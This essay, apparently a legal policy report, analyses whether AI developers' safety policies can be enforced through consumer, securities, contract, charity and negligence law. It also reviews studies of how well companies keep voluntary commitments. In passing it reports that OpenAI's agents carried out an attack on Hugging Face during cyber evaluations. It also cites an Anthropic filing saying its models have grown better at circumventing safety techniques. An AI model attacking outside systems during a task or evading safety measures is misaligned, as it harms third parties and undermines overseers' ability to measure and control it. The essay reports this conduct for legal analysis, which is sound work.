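Developers may also claim free speech protection, since a safety policy contributes to a public debate as well as promoting a product. Nike tried this defence after an activist, Marc Kasky, accused it of lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, because the company was describing its own operations to an audience that included customers. Kasky could therefore sue over any statements that were false. The parties settled before a trial, so no court decided whether Nike had told the truth.

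### Is a company's own policy a "code of conduct"?

Under Article 6(2)(b) of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking commitments in a code of conduct. This applies only if the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm" and can be verified. The trader must have undertaken to be bound by the code and must say so in its marketing or other dealings with consumers. The breach must also be likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as paying for a subscription, that they would not otherwise have taken.

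The EU's code of practice for AI models probably counts as a code of conduct, because companies that sign it accept a common set of rules that the law does not impose. But a signatory could argue that it has stated only an "intent to adhere", which is weaker than an undertaking to be bound. The directive's blacklist, which is simpler to apply, prohibits a company from claiming to have signed a code when it has not, whatever effect the claim has on consumers.

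It is less clear whether a policy that one company writes for itself qualifies as a code. Article 2 defines a code as "an agreement or set of rules" that sets out the behaviour of "traders who undertake to be bound" by it. A company can write a set of rules without making an agreement with anyone. Under the same article, the "code owner", who is responsible for writing and revising the code, can be "a trader". On that reading, Anthropic could be both the owner of its policy and the only trader bound by it.

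The plural "traders", however, supports a narrower reading, and so does Recital 20. The recital describes codes as a means for traders to apply the directive "in specific economic fields" and encourages code owners to control unfair practices. That suggests a code for an industry, overseen by someone other than the trader. Because the definition is open to interpretation, a court could properly use the recital to prefer the narrower reading. That reading seems more likely to prevail, though the wording doesn't exclude the broader one.

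Even on the wider reading, Anthropic could dispute that it has said it is bound. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes how it is "meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". The phrase suggests that it already complies with some commitments but not yet with others, and a reader can't tell which. The word "voluntary" doesn't settle whether Anthropic has said it is bound, because companies join every code of conduct voluntarily.

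A consumer authority could avoid the dispute by relying on Article 6(1), the directive's general rule on misleading actions. It covers false or deceptive information about "the extent of the trader's commitments" and does not require a code of conduct. But the authority would have to show that the information misled people when the company gave it, so a sincere promise that the company later broke might not be enough.

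Since 27 September 2026, stricter EU rules have required companies that make claims about their future environmental performance to have clear and verifiable commitments, a realistic plan with measurable targets, and regular checks by an independent expert. Without these, the claim can be misleading even if the company has not broken its promise. The rules do not cover AI safety, although they would suit claims such as "we will protect our models from theft" quite well.

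### What investors can complain about

US investors have two main ways to sue. Rule 10b-5 prohibits materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling any security, but investors must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to the registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public. Investors who bought those shares can sue the company over a material falsehood in that statement without proving intent.

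A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think that it significantly changed the total mix of information. In consumer law, materiality depends on what matters to consumers instead. A customer may care whether a model is safe to use, while an investor may care whether a skipped test will lead to lawsuits, delays or lost customers.

US courts often decline to treat codes of ethics as statements of fact. Hewlett-Packard promoted its standards of business conduct after a spying scandal in 2006. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 when an investigation found that he had broken those standards, and the share price fell. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017. It held that the code was "inherently aspirational" because it set out how staff should behave and did not imply that they always did. If every breach of an ethics code were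 securities fraud, shareholders could sue over almost any misconduct.

Courts call a boast puffery if it is so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. "We have the highest ethical standards" is usually puffery, because it can't be proved false.

Signet, a large jewellery company, had less success with these arguments. Many women who worked there had accused it of discrimination and harassment. Signet publicly disputed this, while its code of conduct said it based employment decisions solely on merit. In 2018 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the shareholders' claims about the code. The judge thought investors could take such statements seriously when a company used them to answer specific accusations. Signet settled in 2020 for $240 million, which also covered claims about its lending business.

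A developer could make the same mistake. Before Anthropic listed its shares, a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That phrase is close to puffery, but Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which are more specific. If it had failed to run the tests it mentioned, an investor could compare the case with Signet's.

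### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement in October 2026 and priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November. The 980 million shares offered were worth about $81 billion at that price (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had ruled out a 2026 listing and gave safety as a reason, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

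The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to the company's "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", which a court would probably regard as a general statement of values. The risk factors, which fill about 90 of the roughly 300 pages, are more concrete and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards are "incomplete", that they "have been and may in the future again" be bypassed, and that they may not work as intended. The words "have been" matter because in 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when it already had. By admitting past failures, Anthropic avoids that mistake and makes it hard for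 an investor to claim later that the company presented its safeguards as reliable.

Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Someone who bought shares after this warning could hardly complain that the tests turned out to be imperfect, but they could still complain if the company had told them it ran a test that it did not run.

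Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If so, Anthropic promises investors less in the filing than many people who follow the company might expect, which gives investors fewer grounds to sue.

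Anthropic's safety record is probably material. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety "central to its brand" and advises investors to look for disclosures about incidents, governance and testing. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged the company to postpone the offering until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Neither article proves that a particular missed test would move the share price, but Anthropic would struggle to argue that investors don't care about safety at all.

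US law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Judges may still dismiss a claim about a forecast when clear warnings accompanied it, which is another reason Anthropic's long list of risks is useful to it.

### The sample promise under the three laws

The hypothetical developer that skipped its biological weapons test could face all three kinds of claim, and the draft it chose affects each one.

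| Draft | US consumer law | EU rule on codes of conduct | US investor law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Deceptive only if the developer did not really try | Not covered, because the commitment is aspirational | Probably no claim, unless the aim was insincere |
| Firm promise | Deceptive if it was insincere, or stayed online after the release | Covered if the policy is a code and the developer said it was bound | Misleading if it was insincere, or the developer repeated it after the release |
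| Firm promise with a revision clause | As for the firm promise, but a new version published before the release is a good defence | Doubtful, because the commitment may not be firm | As for the firm promise, but harder to prove |

When a customer reads the promise matters more than the table shows. Suppose the developer releases the untested model on Tuesday but leaves the promise on its website until Friday. The promise may have been sincere when a customer read it and subscribed in January, but someone who subscribes on Wednesday is told that the company does not release untested models, a day after it released one. The FTC would build its case around the Wednesday subscriber.

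The same goes for investors. If the developer's registration statement included the promise and took effect in January, a Section 11 claim would be weak, because courts judge the document as it stood when it took effect. If the developer sold its shares on Wednesday with the promise still in the document, the claim would be much stronger. The developer could not defend itself by showing that its lawyers had forgotten to update the text.

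### Vague words, changed policies and silent readers

Claims of this kind often fail because, as with the draft that states an aim, someone would need evidence of what the developer intended. The same problem arises under SB 53 and with Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider pausing". The FTC may ask for internal documents before it sues, but private claimants usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can get such documents.

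A revision clause is a limited defence. It can show that a reasonable reader would not have expected the promise to last forever, but it doesn't give notice that the promise has already lapsed. The FTC warned in its 1983 statement that fine print may not correct a misleading impression, so a clause on the last page of a long policy might not correct the impression created by a bold promise on the company's home page. The clause is most useful to a developer that announces the change prominently before releasing the model.

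The need to prove reliance, meaning that somebody believed the statement and acted on it, depends on who is suing. The FTC and the European authorities don't have to prove it, because they ask how a reasonable or average consumer would react. Since 2004, private claimants under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money because of the practice, which in a case about false statements usually means showing that they relied on the statements. Few ChatGPT subscribers could honestly testify that they read the Preparedness Framework before paying.

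Investors in listed companies can more easily show that they relied on a statement. US courts presume that the market price reflects public statements, so a shareholder who never read the safety policy may still have paid too much because of it. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price. In a 2021 case against Goldman Sachs, the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic the statement was when deciding this, and in 2023 an appeals court ended the shareholders' class action. Goldman had made only broad claims about integrity and managing conflicts of interest, whereas a firm promise to run a named test before every release is much less generic.

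The presumption of reliance does not help people who buy shares in a private company such as OpenAI, because those shares have no efficient public market. These buyers would normally have to prove that they relied on the promise themselves, though a large investor that asked about safety before signing might have emails that show it did.

None of these claims is designed for the people a dangerous model might hurt most. Someone who fell ill from a pathogen that an amateur grew with the untested model's help would probably never have bought the product, owned the shares or read the promise.

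## Can contract, charity or negligence law enforce a safety promise?

Contract law generally enforces a safety promise only if the developer made it as part of a bargain, and charity law only if the promise is tied to charitable money or a charitable mission. Negligence law can help people who never dealt with the developer, such as someone who fell ill from a pathogen that an amateur grew with a model's help. But it enforces a general duty to take reasonable care, and courts treat the developer's promise mainly as evidence.

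### Why a published policy is usually not a contract

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and, in English and American law, an exchange in which each side gives something. A developer that puts a safety policy on its website asks readers for nothing in return, and a reader who finds the policy reassuring has neither accepted an offer nor given anything in exchange.

A public statement can still be an offer if it specifies something for others to do in return. In 1891 a London company advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its "smoke ball" as directed. Louisa Carlill used one, caught influenza and sued, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay. A developer that offers a reward for getting past its model's safeguards is probably bound in the same way. The firm draft of the sample promise, "We will not release a new model until we have tested it", differs from these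 offers because it doesn't specify anything for others to do.

After the September 2001 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passengers' data to NASA for a security study, although its website's privacy policy had promised to restrict such sharing. Passengers sued for breach of contract. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the claim because broad statements of company policy do not usually create contracts, and because the passengers did not allege that they had read the policy.

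Even a subscriber who read the sample promise before paying would struggle to enforce it as a contract. Terms of service often state that they are the whole agreement, which helps the developer keep its safety policy out of the contract. If she proved a breach, she could recover only her own loss, perhaps part of her subscription fee.

### When somebody relied on the promise

American courts sometimes enforce a promise that was not part of a bargain, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The person who made the promise must have had reason to expect somebody to rely on it, somebody must have relied on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. In 1982 Dan Cohen, a campaign worker in the race for governor of Minnesota, gave reporters damaging records about a rival candidate after they promised not to name him as the source. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost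 his job. The state's Supreme Court found no enforceable contract but in 1992 upheld a $200,000 award under promissory estoppel.

An employee probably has the best chance of using promissory estoppel against a developer. Suppose an engineer turns down a better-paid job because the developer's recruiter shows her its firm promise to test a model before release and says the company will keep it. If the developer then releases the model untested and she resigns, she could claim the salary she gave up. She would have to prove that the promise was clear and that she took the job because of it. A revision clause would make her reliance look less reasonable. A court would be unlikely to order the developer to run the test, because it can limit the remedy to what fairness requires. In England she would probably have no claim, since courts there generally accept promissory estoppel only as a defence.

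### Putting the promise in an agreement

These problems largely disappear if the developer copies the promise into a signed agreement. A hospital could insist on a clause that bars the developer from supplying any model before finishing the biological weapons test. If the developer broke the clause, the hospital could claim damages and perhaps end the contract. An investor could make its next payment conditional on the test, which might influence the developer more than a lawsuit would.

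A contract protects the people who negotiated it, whose priorities may differ from the public's. The hospital can agree to drop the clause in exchange for a discount. Outsiders may never learn the clause existed, and they usually can't enforce it unless the parties meant to give them that right.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 without a written contract. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why, Musk's lawyer said that Musk's relationship with Sam Altman had been "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). Musk sued in August 2024, and his claims at first included breach of express and implied contract, according to Midpage (2025), a legal research service. In October 2025 he chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead of implied contract.

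He argued mainly that the donations had created a charitable trust, which binds an organisation to use property for a particular charitable purpose. He relied on what the founders wrote when they set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial, quotes several of their statements. They wrote that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" and would not be "organized for the private gain of any person". They also agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement".

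A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would be open source, neither of which was about safety. OpenAI replied that he had only supported its general mission. In March 2025, the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial and called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

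OpenAI also argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust, but the judge disagreed. California courts once left these cases to the attorney general. Since 1964 they have also allowed suits by people with a special interest in a trust, and the judge held that a donor who creates a trust has such an interest. Members of the public do not, partly because courts want to protect charities from a flood of lawsuits.

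Musk also had written evidence of what the other side was thinking, which people who sue over broken promises rarely have. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that he supported the nonprofit structure, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed to it. He wrote that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. Musk nevertheless dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. His claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained.

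On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed both claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and in 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, but Musk maintained that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023.

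Musk had asked for Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and an enormous sum of money. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The case therefore leaves open whether a founding statement can bind an AI developer. A donor who wants to enforce the sample promise should make the biological weapons test a written condition of the gift, and sue promptly if the developer breaks that condition. But most frontier developers are not charities and take no donations, so there is usually no trust to enforce.

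Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, only its shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. Courts accept directors' informed and disinterested decisions unless no person of sound judgment would have made them, so a shareholder who sued over one skipped test would probably lose.

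### The terms OpenAI accepted in October 2025

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings did not have to show that they had donated anything to OpenAI. OpenAI had planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Under pressure from the two attorneys general, it instead created a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls.

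The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI, contains three important safety terms. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on these issues. The committee can also halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

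OpenAI cannot revise the memorandum on its own, unlike its Preparedness Framework, because ending the memorandum requires both parties' written consent. Attorney General Bonta could ask the superior court in San Francisco, which resolves disputes under the memorandum, to order OpenAI to comply, but the memorandum sets no fine for a breach. It also applies only to its parties, so a Californian who suspects a breach can do little more than write to the attorney general.

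Jennings obtained similar commitments as a condition of not objecting to the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

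The terms regulate who decides and for what reasons, but they do not require a particular test. Breaking the sample promise, if OpenAI had made it in its Preparedness Framework, would not alone breach the memorandum, which states that it contains everything the parties agreed. But directors who approved the release without the test to avoid losing revenue to a competitor would violate the rule that only the mission counts. They might answer that OpenAI can serve its mission only if it stays among the leading developers, and a judge would find that hard to disprove.

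The OpenAI Charter could affect such a dispute. In the memorandum, OpenAI agrees to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. A court could therefore use it to interpret the word "mission", much as the Court of Justice used Recital 71. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. The memorandum does not directly require OpenAI to keep that promise, but the promise would make it harder for directors to defend a rushed release as part of the mission.

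Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's case that it had twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But the campaign found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who became its second director without a seat on the corporation's board. The other nine of its eleven directors sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, so most of the people supervising the company also run it.

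### A company's policy as evidence of negligence

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her harm. The harm must usually be physical injury or damage to property. She can use the safety policy as evidence even if she never read it.

A company's own policy does not decide how much care the law requires. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in a Wal-Mart garden department in Indiana, and a jury awarded her $420,000. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could treat the store's employee manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care. In 2002 the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. The jury could see the manual, the court held, but the legal standard is what a reasonable person would do, and a company may choose to do more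 than that.

Industry practice is also evidence of what reasonable care requires. If every other frontier developer tests its models for biological weapons risks before release, a jury may conclude that a careful developer does so. But a developer can be negligent even if it does what the rest of its industry does. In 1932 a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few operators supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

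The firm promise would help the person sickened by the pathogen show that the danger was foreseeable, but causation would be harder to prove. She would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem, that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model, and that the amateur could not have succeeded without the model's help. The developer would also blame the amateur, since courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's deliberate crime. A policy written to prevent that crime would weaken this defence.

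Hugging Face would not face the last difficulty if it sued OpenAI, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after a server crash. A jury might well find that careless. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face's losses were mostly financial, which negligence law often does not cover.

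### Duties a company takes on voluntarily

A person who has no duty to help may acquire one by starting to help. In 1951 a tug ran aground off Louisiana near a lighthouse whose light had gone out. The US Coast Guard did not have to operate a lighthouse there, but the Supreme Court held in 1955 that once the Coast Guard did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or to warn sailors that it was out.

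Under the usual American rule, someone who undertakes to protect others and does so carelessly is liable if the carelessness increases the risk of harm, or if harm results because people relied on the protection. The sample promise fits this rule badly, because skipping a test leaves the public in no more danger than if the developer had never promised one, unless somebody relied on the promise. The person who fell ill had probably never heard of it. But a government laboratory might have relied on it and cancelled its own test of the model, which would make her claim more like the sailors'.

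### Soft law in the case against Shell

Dutch judges have gone further in using non-binding texts to define a company's duty of care. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell over climate change under a provision of the Dutch Civil Code that makes it unlawful to violate unwritten rules of proper social conduct. In May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut the group's net carbon dioxide emissions, including those of its customers, to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030. The court drew on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which bind no company, to define this unwritten duty. It said the principles had such wide international support that it did not matter whether Shell had committed itself to them.

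The appeal court set the order aside on 12 November 2024. It also consulted soft law and agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which one oil company had to cut them. It doubted that ordering Shell to cut its customers' emissions would help, since Shell could comply by selling less fuel, which other companies would then supply. Shell had set a target of halving emissions from its own operations by 2030 compared with 2016, and had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023, so the court saw no threatened breach there that would justify an order. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025 and in May announced a second case, against Shell's investment in new oil and gas fields.

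A Dutch court could use the same method to decide what care an AI developer owes. It would probably give more weight to a text with broad support, such as the EU's code of practice or the promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul, than to one developer's policy. An order to test a model for biological weapons risks before release would be easier to define than a percentage of global emissions. But developers disagree about which results make a model too dangerous to release, so a claimant would face much the same problem as Milieudefensie on that question.

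### Preventing harm or paying for it

For a danger like a pathogen, a court order that stops the release is far more useful than compensation afterwards. Contract, charity and negligence law differ a good deal in whether they offer such an order.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Usually only the parties | A term and a breach | Damages, or an order if money is not enough |
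| Promissory estoppel (US) | People who relied on the promise | A clear promise and reasonable reliance | Usually compensation for what they gave up |
| Charitable trust (California) | The attorney general, trustees and some donors | A specific charitable purpose and a breach of it | An order to respect the purpose, or repayment to the charity |
| OpenAI's restructuring terms | The two attorneys general | A breach of the terms | Probably an order to comply |
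| Negligence (US) | People who suffered harm | Carelessness that caused the harm | Damages |
| Dutch duty of care | Those affected and qualifying groups | A duty and an actual or threatened breach | An order or damages |

Public nuisance law offers another way to seek an order. It lets a public official ask a court to end a danger to the community, without an injured person having to sue. California Attorney General Bonta based part of his November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack on public nuisance. His argument resembles a negligence claim, since he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. He must still persuade the court that this testing amounts to a nuisance.

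Timing is an obstacle even where a court could order a developer to keep its promise. Outsiders usually learn only after the release that a developer skipped a test, and a court cannot easily recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. A customer or investor with a contractual right to see the test results before release has a much better chance of going to court in time.

### Does this punish the most open developers?

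If courts use safety policies as evidence, a developer that publishes a detailed policy gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise publishing less. Suppose two developers skip the same test and the same harm follows, but only one had published a policy warning of the danger. That developer's victim can quote the warning to show that the danger was foreseeable, while the other developer's victim has to prove this from other sources.

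The objection is a strong reason not to treat a policy as the legal standard, and it is one reason the Indiana court's ruling for Wal-Mart makes sense. It is a weaker reason not to use the policy as evidence of what the developer knew. The victim of the silent developer can quote the first developer's policy to show what the industry understood, and can demand internal documents if her case gets far enough. A developer that follows its published policy also gains good evidence that it was careful, as Shell did from its own target.

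Juries may not keep the two uses apart, however, and the silent developer keeps an advantage until a court orders it to hand over documents. American evidence law already deals with a similar problem. Someone who falls on a company's staircase can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. That rule does not cover a policy published before the harm, but lawmakers could extend the idea. They could bar claimants from using a stricter-than-required policy to prove what reasonable care was, while still letting them use it to prove that the developer knew about the danger.

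## Do developers keep unenforceable promises, and promise less once they can be enforced?

Developers keep many safety promises that nobody can enforce, but their record is uneven and outsiders can check only part of it. There is less evidence on whether they promise less once their promises become legally enforceable. So far, the documents they write for regulators cover more risks than their voluntary policies do, though sometimes in little detail.

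### Scores for the White House commitments

The most detailed study of promise-keeping covers the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked all 16 companies against them. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

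The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, and the other five earned at most two of the three points. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is possible with those scores. Companies also did poorly (34.4%) on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

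The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. That average is inflated because half the companies made no such models and most of those got the points automatically; the eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. Every company described what its models could do, which it would want to tell customers anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. This suggests that companies most readily keep promises that also help them sell products. The scores can't prove this, since nobody knows what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

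A company could score zero in this study without breaking a commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights. The researchers also awarded some points generously. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

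Public documents are even less useful for catching a company that quietly breaks a promise. If the hypothetical developer that skipped its biological weapons test had published a detailed account of its testing programme that left this out, a researcher relying on its documents would probably give it full marks.

### The Seoul frameworks and the 2026 index

The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish one by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve of the twenty published one, some of them late. The other eight still hadn't by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports. The French developer Mistral was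 also among the eight.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, applied a stricter test than whether a company had published a document. It graded the original sixteen companies on the whole promise. None scored above a B-, and six failed, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised far more without devising new provisions. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped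 write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, but they help explain why it is so hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for the biggest decisions, including whether to pause, which makes those commitments almost impossible to break.

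The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses conduct as well as text. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

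The grades therefore depend heavily on how much safety the reviewers think is enough. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. This finding is easier to verify, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

The two assessments rank some companies differently, because a company can make better promises than a rival and still have a worse safety record. Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind for its framework (21% to 20%), but in the index Meta gets a D+ and Google DeepMind a C. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same difference with an earlier index. They explain that Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework, while other assessments also count safety research and published test results.

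### Was Google's safety report late?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after release, and added details of specific tests on 28 April.

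In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It added that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model.

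In Seoul, Google promised to "publicly report" what its models can do and the risks it has assessed. Most people would take that to mean that the report will be available when they start using the model. Google can fairly answer that the text sets no deadline and that a team that has to publish on launch day may rush its tests, but it could have said in advance if it wanted three extra weeks.

Google's position on outside testing is weaker. Signatories promised to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes took part in testing. According to PauseAI, none of the reports Google published between April and June named the outside testers or stated whether any government was involved. Google didn't confirm the UK institute's role until August, when it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the release. That probably didn't breach the wording, which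 tells companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", but an institute that gets a model only after its release can't warn anyone beforehand.

Google had given another reason in April, when a product manager said that the model was an "experimental" release and that a model card would follow the full launch. By then Google had offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. California's SB 53 now requires a report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model. Its definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could try the same argument. A court would be unlikely to accept it for a release on that scale.

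OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That may well be right under the White House commitments, whose July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. OpenAI's answer also shows how a company benefits from deciding for itself which models its promises cover. SB 53 removes most of that choice by defining frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them.

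xAI's case is harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its own framework to share evaluation results.

Google and OpenAI relied on gaps in the wording of their promises, and neither said it was free to ignore a voluntary one. OpenAI did the same in the later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when its framework was already backed by California law. Companies evidently care whether people believe they kept their word, even when no court can punish them.

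### Do companies write less for regulators?

A lawyer might advise a developer to make fewer firm commitments in its safety policy, because a regulator or plaintiff could use any of them against it. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, is a good test of whether developers follow the lawyer's advice. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks and defined its severity levels. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The EU's code of practice then named harmful manipulation as one of the risks that signatories must assess, and in May 2026 OpenAI included it in its compliance framework, the Frontier Governance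 Framework.

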